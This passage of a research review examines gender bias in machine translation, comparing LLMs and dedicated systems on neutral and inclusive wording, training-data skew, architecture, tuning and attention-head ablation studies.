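The task description had by far the most influence on how Qwen labelled a sentence. Words such as "he" and "she" also had a strong influence where they occurred, but the rest of the English sentence mattered little. Qwen may therefore label a sentence neutral simply because it finds no such word. That works on this test, where the ambiguous sentences contain no gender cues by design, but it might fail when the gender depends on a less obvious clue.

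The label also influenced neutral and gendered translations about equally. The neutral example translations and the list of techniques had more influence, which fits the finding that detailed prompts help. Qwen seems to need more help with how to write neutrally than with when to do it.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* tested only LLMs, so its results don't show how they compare with dedicated translation systems. The researchers first tried two models made for translation or European languages, but left them out because EuroLLM mostly failed to follow the required output format and a version of TowerInstruct translated very poorly into Greek. Training for translation helped an earlier version of TowerInstruct follow "he" and "she", but it does not guarantee that a model can carry out extra instructions.

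The researchers used GPT-4o to decide whether each translation was neutral. It agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000, though only on 89% in German and Greek. A translation that mentioned several people counted as neutral only if it avoided gender for all of them.

### Why German plurals are more often neutral

*Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) tested eight systems on 115 English nouns for people, such as "counsellor" and "donor", without asking for neutral wording. The table leaves out Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google that mistranslated 39 of the singular nouns. "Neutral" here includes forms with a gender star, such as "Berater\*in", but the other seven systems produced only one, from DeepL.

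| System | Type | Singular: masculine | Singular: neutral | Plural: masculine | Plural: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | Service | 108 | 2 | 106 | 6 |
| Google Translate | Service | 107 | 1 | 105 | 6 |
| NLLB-200 | Dedicated model | 111 | 1 | 108 | 5 |
| OPUS-MT | Dedicated model | 110 | 0 | 105 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | LLM | 107 | 1 | 101 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | LLM | 108 | 1 | 105 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | LLM | 107 | 2 | 101 | 8 |

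Every system used more neutral forms in the plural, and German grammar explains much of this. A male relative is "der Angehörige" and a female one "die Angehörige", but the plural is "die Angehörigen" for everyone. Some neutral nouns are also common mainly in the plural, such as "Praktizierende" for "practitioners". The singular "practitioner" usually becomes the masculine "Praktiker".

The LLMs produced slightly more neutral plurals than the dedicated systems, but the result was reversed when the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and DeepL on plural nouns in real text. In 433 passages from parliamentary debates and Wikipedia, DeepL's translations of the nouns were neutral or inclusive in 77 (18%) and GPT-3.5's in 62 (14%). Both systems used neutral forms mainly for nouns like "travellers" and "respondents", where such forms are already standard.

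Neutral forms were much more common in these German passages than in the Italian ones from Amazon, DeepL and GPT-4, where the share was about 3%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the German test used only plurals and judged one noun per passage, while a neutral Italian translation may have to avoid several gendered words.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label the gender of the German nouns. In the parliamentary passages, each model recognized only three of the 26 neutral forms. GPT-4o did much better as a judge in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, where it had detailed guidelines and eight examples. The quality of automatic labels therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

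### Non-binary pronouns in commercial services

A neutral translation is especially important when the source refers to a person who does not use "he" or "she". Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (*What about em?*, 2023) tested Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL before these services were known to use LLMs. The services translated 164 English sentences with "he", "she", singular "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ey". The target languages were Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi), and native speakers assessed the results.

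Singular "they" caused basic grammatical errors. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. When a service translated "they" as an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral in 65% of cases, excluding Farsi, which has no gendered pronouns. In one German translation, "them", referring to a guard, became "ihm" (him).

The services copied "xe" and "ey" into the translation in about 58% of cases. When they translated these pronouns instead, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Copying avoids calling the person a man or a woman, but it can leave a word that makes no sense in the translation. One translation turned "eir ring" (the person's ring) into "einen Eir-Ring", which reads as though "Eir" were a type of ring.

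Translation into English was no better. The services never translated the Danish neutral pronoun "hen" as singular "they", and wrote "he" in about 72% of cases. English has a suitable word here, so the errors did not arise only because the target language lacked one.

These figures describe the services as they were several years ago. They also come from a small set of sentences, many containing pronouns that most users would rarely enter.

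### LLMs and inclusive French

*FairTranslate* tested whether LLMs translate singular "they" into inclusive French. Its 806 inclusive sentences are about 62 occupations, and their reference translations use forms such as "iel" and "un.e". Four open LLMs translated the sentences with a plain request, then with each of three additions to it. The first addition told the model that it had no gender bias and was friendly to LGBTQA+ people, the second listed inclusive French forms, and the third combined the two. The table shows how many of the 806 translations contained an inclusive form.

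| Model | Plain request | Statement about bias | List of forms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

The best result is below 11%. This understates what the models could do, because 310 of the 806 English sentences contain no pronoun or other sign that inclusive French is wanted. Those 310 sentences also appear in the test with masculine and feminine reference translations. If all 86 of Llama 3.3's inclusive translations came from the other 496 sentences, its rate on those would be about 17%.

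The prompts also only weakly encouraged inclusive French. The list of French forms came with a note to use them "only if explicitly requested", and the translation request that followed did not ask for them. The researchers added a second note to use ordinary masculine or feminine forms otherwise, because the models had started to make every sentence inclusive. The low numbers therefore show that a model rarely uses inclusive French without being asked, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can.

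Some errors came from reading singular "they" in the English as plural. In 246 sentences containing "they", Gemma 2 mostly used a French plural, usually "ils". Even with the more detailed prompts, plurals made up nearly half of its translations. Only a few of the sentences can be read as plural. The other models had similar problems and were often worse. Google Translate and DeepL made the same mistake with "their" when translating into Greek, so it is not specific to one type of system.

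### New Italian endings on request

Results differ when the prompt includes a clear request and examples. In *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) asked four LLMs to translate 841 English sentences into Italian, using either an asterisk or a schwa in place of gendered endings. They tested no dedicated translation model because none supported these forms.

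The main score is the percentage of words needing a new ending that the model included and spelled correctly. A model loses points if it uses a gendered ending or a different word. With an instruction but no examples, GPT-4 scored 42.6% for the asterisk and 28.2% for the schwa. The schwa is harder because it has separate singular and plural forms. GPT-4's best result was 58.8%, for the schwa, with eight examples that each gave an ordinary masculine translation before the inclusive one. Mixtral, an open LLM, reached 49.0% with the asterisk.

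Both models also put the new endings where they did not belong. In its best setting, GPT-4 produced nearly half as many misplaced endings as there were words that needed one. Mixtral once translated "to remain silent" as "rimanerə in silenziə", which adds a schwa to a verb and to the noun for silence. Such errors make a text hard to read, so a translation can be unusable even if it scores well on the words that need the new endings.

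TowerInstruct never produced a new ending without examples, and its scores stayed below 14% with them. This may be because the schwa and the asterisk are almost absent from its final-stage training data. Llama 2, with ten times as many parameters, generally did worse, so size alone did not help.

### Does neutral wording make translations worse?

GPT-4's Italian translations provide some support for the objection that neutral wording makes sentences clumsy or less precise. In a sentence about the murder of journalists and human rights activists, it wrote "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" (people working in journalism) and then "persone" again for the activists. Two of the three evaluators found the repetition awkward. The third rejected the translation, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist. In another sentence, "three actors in this field" became "tre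 persone" (three people), which loses the meaning of "actors".

Longer phrases are also easier to accept in a parliamentary speech than in a conversation or a novel. Piergentili and colleagues note that they suit mainly formal and institutional texts, and that some words, such as Italian terms for family members, are very hard to make neutral. GeNTE cannot be used to measure how often neutral wording is impractical, because its creators made sure every ambiguous sentence had a workable neutral translation. Results on GeNTE may therefore be too optimistic for other kinds of text.

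When GPT-4 had a good prompt, the evaluators fully accepted most of its neutral wording. They agreed much more on whether a translation was neutral (0.89) than on whether it was acceptable (0.48), on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. All three knew neutral language well, so readers who rarely see it might be stricter. Opinions may also change as such wording becomes more familiar.

Automatic quality scores aren't enough to judge gender-neutral translations, because many of them rate neutral translations lower even when they are correct. In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) test LLMs that rewrite Italian text, and measure neutrality separately from fidelity to the original meaning. Separate measures at least show when a system has made a text more neutral by losing information.

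Another objection is that neutral wording can erase a gender that the source states. One mGeNTE sentence uses "he" for "the Commissioner", but the neutral Italian version, "il membro della Commissione" (the member of the Commission), does not show that the Commissioner is a man. This loss may not matter in a policy debate, but it would in a text about the first woman to hold an office.

The LLMs in the mGeNTE tests mostly avoided this error by using gendered forms when the English stated the gender, as their prompt explicitly required. The 2024 prompts for GPT-4 included no such rule, and the researchers tried them only on ambiguous sentences, so GPT-4 might have removed stated genders as well. A user who asks for neutral wording should therefore specify that it applies only where the source leaves the gender open, as Gkovedarou and colleagues did in their Greek test.

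All the LLMs in the mGeNTE and FairTranslate tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write neutral text more reliably. Research has continued on narrower questions. For example, *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the kind of gender-fair wording in an Italian text affects how often its German translation includes non-binary people.

Neutral wording does not suit every non-binary person, because it hides their gender. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed fewer than 50 people, many of them non-binary or transgender, about how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular choice was a matching pronoun in the other language, but there was no consensus. When German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", some repeated Liam's name, some left out the pronoun, some wrote "die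 Person" and some used the new pronoun "dey". The researchers recommend letting users choose where possible, and otherwise avoiding gendered pronouns that could be wrong.

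## Experiments on training data, architecture and tuning as causes

Dedicated translation models and LLMs differ in training data, architecture and later tuning. Most comparisons change all three at once, and often the prompt as well, so they cannot show which difference affects gender bias. A few experiments vary a single factor or examine what happens inside a model while it translates.

### Men's and women's speech in Europarl

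Researchers know most about the training data of dedicated models. One common source is Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates with their translations. According to *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), men spoke 67.39% of the sentences in Europarl's English-French part. Women's share was 32% to 33% in each of ten language pairs, because largely the same speeches appear in all of them. Men spoke more than women in every age group except 20 to 30, which supplied only 0.71% of the sentences.

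Vanmassenhove argues that this 2:1 ratio most likely makes masculine words more frequent in the data, and therefore more probable in translations of ambiguous sentences. But the ratio describes who spoke, and a speaker's gender directly affects only words about the speaker, such as French "convaincu" or "convaincue" (convinced). Words for other people can be far more lopsided than 2:1. In one French training set from Europarl, "président" occurs 93,774 times and "présidente" 1,490 times, a ratio of 63 to 1. Many of these occurrences are probably greetings to whoever is chairing the session.

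### How training makes frequent forms more frequent

The counts of "président" come from *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021), which tested whether translation systems copy such proportions or exaggerate them. The researchers trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from Europarl: an older statistical system that translates phrase by phrase, an LSTM neural network, and a Transformer, the design behind most current translation models and LLMs. Each system then translated the English half of its own training data. This is the easiest test, because the training data included a French version of every sentence.

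| French text | "président" | "présidents" | "présidente" | "présidentes" | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 | 0.5% |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 | 0.6% |

The Transformer produced "présidente" 59% less often than the training data and never produced "présidentes". It also produced "président" slightly less often, but the masculine singular's share of the four forms rose from 96.4% to 97.3%. In the other two systems, both the number and the share of masculine singulars rose.

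The way systems choose words can explain much of this. Suppose 100 sentences give no clue to a person's gender, and their translations in the training data use a masculine word in 70 cases and a feminine word in 30. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the masculine word a probability of 70% every time. If the system always picks the most likely word, all 100 of its translations will be masculine.

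Some of the missing feminine forms may not be errors. French speakers may also address a woman as "madame le président", with a masculine title, a practice that *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) describes as common. A system that used this form would omit "présidente" but still show that the president is a woman.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues found the same tendency across the vocabulary, which is stronger evidence than a single word. The translations were less varied than the training data on all nine of their measures, for both French and Spanish. Feminine job titles are therefore probably at risk because they are rare, and other rare words are at risk too.

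Vanmassenhove expects balanced training data to help with sentences that state a person's gender. But when the text leaves the gender open, a system that gives only one translation still has to give the person a gender, even if its training data are split 50:50.

### Testing word frequency as a cause

In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) examined whether models translate rare gendered forms less accurately. They counted the masculine and feminine forms of 40 job titles in a sample of about a million sentence pairs per language from OPUS-MT's training data. In German, the masculine forms were nearly ten times as common as the feminine ones, and only seven forms had a gender star. In German, Spanish and Hebrew, OPUS-MT was more accurate on the forms that were more frequent in the sample.

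A competing explanation was the way models split rare words into fragments. Feminine forms usually have more fragments than masculine ones, which could make them harder to produce. OPUS-MT did tend to be less accurate on words with more fragments, but the researchers found no significant link once they took frequency into account. They had only 45 to 67 pairs of job titles per language, so they could have missed a small effect.

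The researchers then changed the data, which gives stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation does. They trained OPUS-MT further on short sentences such as "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of "he" and "she". The training altered only the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word fragments. Accuracy rose and the gap between masculine and feminine nouns narrowed, while general translation quality stayed about the same.

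In a version that also kept each job title in one piece, the German gap between masculine and feminine F1 fell from 9.6 points to 1.1, but the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew from 12.5 to 21.7. The stereotype gap also widened in Spanish. This may be because the model started to write more feminine forms, but mainly for jobs that people associate with women.

This experiment shows that training data can cause gender errors in an encoder-decoder. The improvement may be smaller on other texts, because the training sentences used job titles from WinoMT, the test the researchers used to score the model.

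However, the frequency of each individual word does not fully determine the choice of gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. It examined words describing the speaker, such as Italian "diventato" or "diventata" (become), where the voice may be the only clue to gender. The models had a single public training set, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred. On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70% of a word's occurrences.

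In 86% to 92% of the cases where the main model chose a feminine form, the word was more often masculine in its training data, so the model was not simply using the more common form of each word. Less accurate models of another design showed a similar pattern.

The recordings contained a clue to gender that written text lacks, and the main model got 77% to 81% of the feminine forms right. This shows that such a clue can outweigh a word's frequency, though frequency may still matter. When the researchers replaced the audio information with zeros, the model strongly favored masculine forms. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general bias toward the masculine rather than a separate bias for each word.

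### Web text and the missing test for LLMs

A dedicated model learns from translated pairs, such as "the teacher" with "l'enseignant", so it learns which gender human translators chose. An LLM learns mainly from text in one language at a time. It can learn which job titles are usually masculine from French web pages, and which pronouns tend to go with which jobs from English ones. But it has relatively few paired sentences from which to learn how an English "she" should change a French noun.

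It is unclear whether this makes an LLM more or less biased. Web text is more varied than parliamentary debates, but it also contains stereotypes and masculine forms for people of unspecified gender. None of the studies described here counted gendered words in an LLM's training data and compared them with its translations. The claim that skewed data cause an LLM's masculine default is therefore a reasonable inference, based mainly on experiments with dedicated models. It is hard to check because developers rarely release the data, which is why Conti and colleagues chose older models.

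The contrast between web text and parallel data is also weaker for LLMs that specialize in translation. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) made TowerBase by training Llama 2 on another 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments). A third of this text was parallel, and its sources included Europarl, so some translation LLMs learn from the same European Parliament debates as dedicated models.

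Alves and colleagues also removed sentence pairs that scored low on CometKiwi 22, one of the programs that tend to score masculine translations higher than equally valid feminine ones. The filter may therefore have removed more feminine sentences than masculine ones, but nobody has measured this for TowerBase.

A direct test would be to train the same LLM twice, once on ordinary text and once on text with more feminine forms. This would be expensive, and it would cost less to vary only the text used in later training, as Eluz and colleagues did with OPUS-MT.

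### Different encoder-decoders trained on the same data

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested whether a model's design matters when the data stay the same. They compared three ways of building encoder-decoders for several languages:

- A bilingual system has one encoder and one decoder and handles a single language pair.
- A shared system uses one encoder and one decoder for all the languages.
- A language-specific system has a separate encoder and a separate decoder for each language, trained together.

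They trained the systems on Europarl in English, German, Spanish and French, with about two million sentence pairs per language pair. They then trained the shared and language-specific systems again with a million English-Russian sentence pairs added. The table gives gender accuracy on WinoMT, in percent.

| From English into | Russian in training data? | Bilingual | Shared | Language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
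| German | No | 64.1 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Spanish | No | 46.0 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| French | No | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| German | Yes | 64.1 | 51.7 | 65.5 |
| Spanish | Yes | 46.0 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| French | Yes | 42.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Russian | Yes | 35.5 | 35.4 | 32.1 |

The bilingual systems used only part of the data, so the fairest comparison is between the other two. The language-specific system was more accurate in six of the seven cases, by 0.3 to 13.8 points. The exception was Russian, where all three systems did very badly.

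The shared system's main problem was a strong masculine default. With Russian in the training data, the gap between masculine and feminine nouns in Spanish was 43.4 points for the shared system and 14.6 for the language-specific system. The language-specific system had the larger stereotype gap (21.5 points against 6.8), probably because it produced feminine forms often enough for stereotypes to affect where they appeared.

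These results show that two encoder-decoders can learn different gender behaviour from the same text. They don't fully isolate the effect of design, because a system with a separate encoder and decoder for every language has more parameters in total. Other factors also had large effects. Adding Russian raised the language-specific system's German accuracy by nine points without any change in design, and the bilingual system was 22 points more accurate in German than in French. The paper gives a single score for each system, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

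Costa-jussà and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the models by training a simple classifier to predict a person's gender from the numbers that the encoder produced for the word "the" before the job title. English "the" has no gender, so the classifier could succeed only if the encoder had added information from the rest of the sentence, such as the pronoun. The classifier did better with the language-specific encoders than with the shared one.

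The language-specific system also tended to spread its attention over more of the English sentence, which could help it use a pronoun further away. Both findings fit the accuracy scores. But the researchers did not alter the attention to test whether this changed the translations, so they did not show that attention caused the difference in accuracy.

### Encoder-decoders against decoder-only models

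None of those systems had the decoder-only design of most LLMs, and there is some reason to expect that design to matter. An encoder reads a sentence in both directions, so its numbers for "housekeeper" can reflect a "he" later in the sentence. A decoder-only model normally reads from left to right, so it can connect the two words only after it reaches the pronoun, for example when it writes the Italian article.

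In their March 2026 paper, Manna and colleagues cite evidence that decoder-only models are worse than models with encoders at working out what a word means in context. This may make gender errors more likely, but not unavoidable. TowerPlus, a decoder-only model, adapts the gender of nouns to "he" and "she" far more often than the older encoder-decoders they tested.

A fair test of architecture would train decoder-only and encoder-decoder models on the same text, with the same number of parameters, and repeat the training several times. None of the studies described here did this. Manna and colleagues found that decoder-only models did not generally do better than encoder-decoders, but that finding applies only to the six models they tested.

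In both designs, attention to "she" was stronger and more concentrated than attention to "he" when the model wrote the noun correctly. Manna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models of either design need information from the sentence to overcome a masculine default, which would mean the default is not specific to LLMs.

### One model at three stages of training

The effect of tuning is easier to isolate, because researchers can test the same model before and after it. Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct in this way. They measured each model's prior bias in Italian, defined as how often it used the masculine when the English had "they". They also measured each model's attention to "she" as it wrote the noun, using 195 correctly translated pairs per model.

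These models have many attention heads, and each gives its own weight to every earlier word. The table shows the average weight that two heads in the same layer gave to "she". A value of 0.11 means 11% of the head's attention.

| Model | Masculine share without a cue | Weight on "she", head 10 | Weight on "she", head 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| TowerBase, after further training on general and parallel text | 85.6% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
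| TowerInstruct, after instruction tuning | 75.2% | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The further training increased attention to "she", but it did not reduce the masculine share or make the nouns match the pronouns more often. Both improved only after instruction tuning. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model first became better at detecting the pronoun and only later began to use that information in its output.

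The researchers checked whether these heads react to any pronoun. When the models wrote the noun for the other person in the sentence, the heads gave "she" a weight of no more than 0.04, so they respond mainly when the pronoun is relevant. Even so, the researchers describe the attention results as correlational. A head can give a word a lot of weight without affecting the translation.

Instruction tuning alone does not explain the improvement. Meta's general instruction tuning of Llama 2 barely changed its gender accuracy in the Barcelona tests. TowerInstruct's tuning focused on translation and related tasks, and Alves and colleagues list the gender test set MT-GenEval among its sources, so its training included sentences that researchers designed to test gender accuracy.

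The improvement may therefore come partly from training on gender examples rather than from learning to follow instructions. WinoMT is not on the list, so there is no sign that TowerInstruct was trained on the sentences used to test it. Repeating the tuning without MT-GenEval could help separate the two explanations. Manna and colleagues say it remains unclear which aspects of the tuning made the difference.

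### Better use of pronouns with a stronger masculine default

November 2026 tests by Manna and colleagues show that tuning a model for translation doesn't always weaken its masculine default, though the group's March results suggested that it does. The table gives the share of masculine nouns when the English had no "he" or "she".

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
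| Llama 2 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 76.3% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 78.1% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 89.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

Tuning lowered the masculine share by 8 to 10 points in TowerInstruct and by 8 to 17 points in GemmaX2, but raised it by 3 to 7 points in TowerPlus. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both started from Gemma 2, so the base model cannot explain the opposite effects.

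TowerPlus was also the best at matching nouns to pronouns. The two results are compatible, because a model can write a feminine noun whenever the text has "she" and a masculine one otherwise.

The way developers tuned TowerPlus offers some possible explanations for its stronger default. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tower+*, describe four stages:

- They trained the base model on another 32 billion tokens, about a third of them parallel text.
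- They tuned it on 1.3 million examples of instructions and answers, of which about 22% involved translation.
- They trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.
- They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for passing automatic checks, such as writing dates in the requested format.

TowerInstruct's published recipe has no equivalent of the last two stages. To obtain some of the better and worse answers for translation, Rei and colleagues generated 24 versions of a translation and used the program COMET 22 to choose between them, favouring the version most similar to the others. They then checked the choice with two other models.

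This method could strengthen a masculine default. If 18 of 24 translations of an ambiguous sentence are masculine and six are feminine, a masculine version will resemble more of the others and is more likely to be chosen. Training on many such choices would make the model use masculine forms more often. But the effect might be negligible, because the 24 versions usually differ in more than gender.

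Other preferences came from corrections by professional linguists, who may have followed the convention of using the masculine for people whose gender isn't specified. Nobody has tested either explanation. Rei and colleagues examined what each stage contributed, but their main benchmarks measure translation quality and general abilities, not gender.

"Tuning" can mean different kinds of training, with different effects on how models translate gender. In another example, further training on Basque raised the correlation between Latxa's gender choices and employment figures.

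### Switching off attention heads

To find out whether attention to a pronoun actually affects the translation, Manna and colleagues disabled some of the heads in TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus in their November study. They proceeded as follows:

1. They selected sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly with both "he" and "she". They kept only cases where the model gave the correct article a higher probability than the article of the other gender.
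2. They ranked every head in the model by how much attention it gave the pronoun while the model wrote the article and noun. They made separate rankings for "he" and "she".
3. They switched off the highest-ranked head by setting its output to zero, then the top two, and so on up to 20. Each time, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la" in Italian.
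4. They repeated the procedure with randomly chosen heads.

They left out German because its articles do not always show gender. "Der", for example, can be masculine or feminine depending on the grammatical case.

The table shows how often the more likely article changed gender. The number of heads is the number beyond which switching off more made little further difference.

| Model | Language | Heads switched off | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
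|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 4 (0.4%) | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct | French | 5 (0.5%) | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Spanish | 6 (0.6%) | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | Italian | 12 (1.8%) | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2 | French | 17 (2.5%) | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2 | Spanish | 17 (2.5%) | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 7 (1.0%) | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus | French | 16 (2.4%) | 27.8% | 1.4% |
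| TowerPlus | Spanish | 15 (2.2%) | 19.2% | 0.6% |

In Italian, disabling four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads made it prefer the masculine article in about three quarters of the cases where it had correctly preferred the feminine. Disabling random heads had almost no effect, so the changes did not come from general damage to the model.

Without these heads, the masculine article usually remained the more likely one in sentences with "he", but the feminine article often did not in sentences with "she". Losing the information from the pronoun would affect both about equally if the models treated the two genders alike. The difference is what one would expect if the models default to the masculine article and need the pronoun mainly to override that default.

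Stereotypes still affected some translations when the signal from the pronoun was weaker. With the heads switched off, GemmaX2 changed 67–71% of the correct feminine articles to masculine for women in typically male jobs, but only 24–31% for women in typically female jobs. TowerInstruct changed most feminine articles in both groups. For TowerPlus, the type of job made little difference.

### Other ways a pronoun can affect the translation

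The experiment did not remove all of a pronoun's influence. If it had, the models should have behaved roughly as they do when the text has no "he" or "she". TowerInstruct came close to this for feminine nouns in Italian, where 74% of its choices became masculine, compared with 76% of its nouns when there is no cue. For TowerPlus the figures are 27% and 89%, so "she" must still have had a strong influence through other parts of the model. The comparison is rough because the experiment used only sentences that the model had translated correctly.

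The masculine results fit less well. TowerInstruct writes feminine nouns about 24% of the time in Italian when there is no cue, but only 9.5% of its masculine choices became feminine. Information from "he" may still have reached the article through other words. The researchers ranked heads by their direct attention to the pronoun, so they could have missed heads that pass the information on indirectly.

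The models may therefore use "he" as much as "she" but spread the information over so many heads that switching off a few has little effect, which would also explain the difference between the genders. Manna and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A masculine default is the more likely explanation, because these three models wrote masculine nouns in 69% to 93% of cases without pronouns. Both explanations could be partly true.

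The experiment covered only translation-tuned LLMs and three closely related languages. It included no base model, so it cannot show whether tuning created the important heads or strengthened existing ones. It also included no encoder-decoder, so it cannot explain why LLMs and dedicated models differ. However, a speech translation study that Manna and colleagues cite hints that the pattern is more general. In that study, removing information about the speaker's voice changed feminine forms to masculine far more often than the reverse.

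The experiment shows which parts of a model help to override the masculine default, but not whether that default comes from the original training data, later tuning or both. Manna and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain only the heads that handle gender, which might be easier than balancing the enormous amount of text used to train an LLM, but they have not yet tried this.
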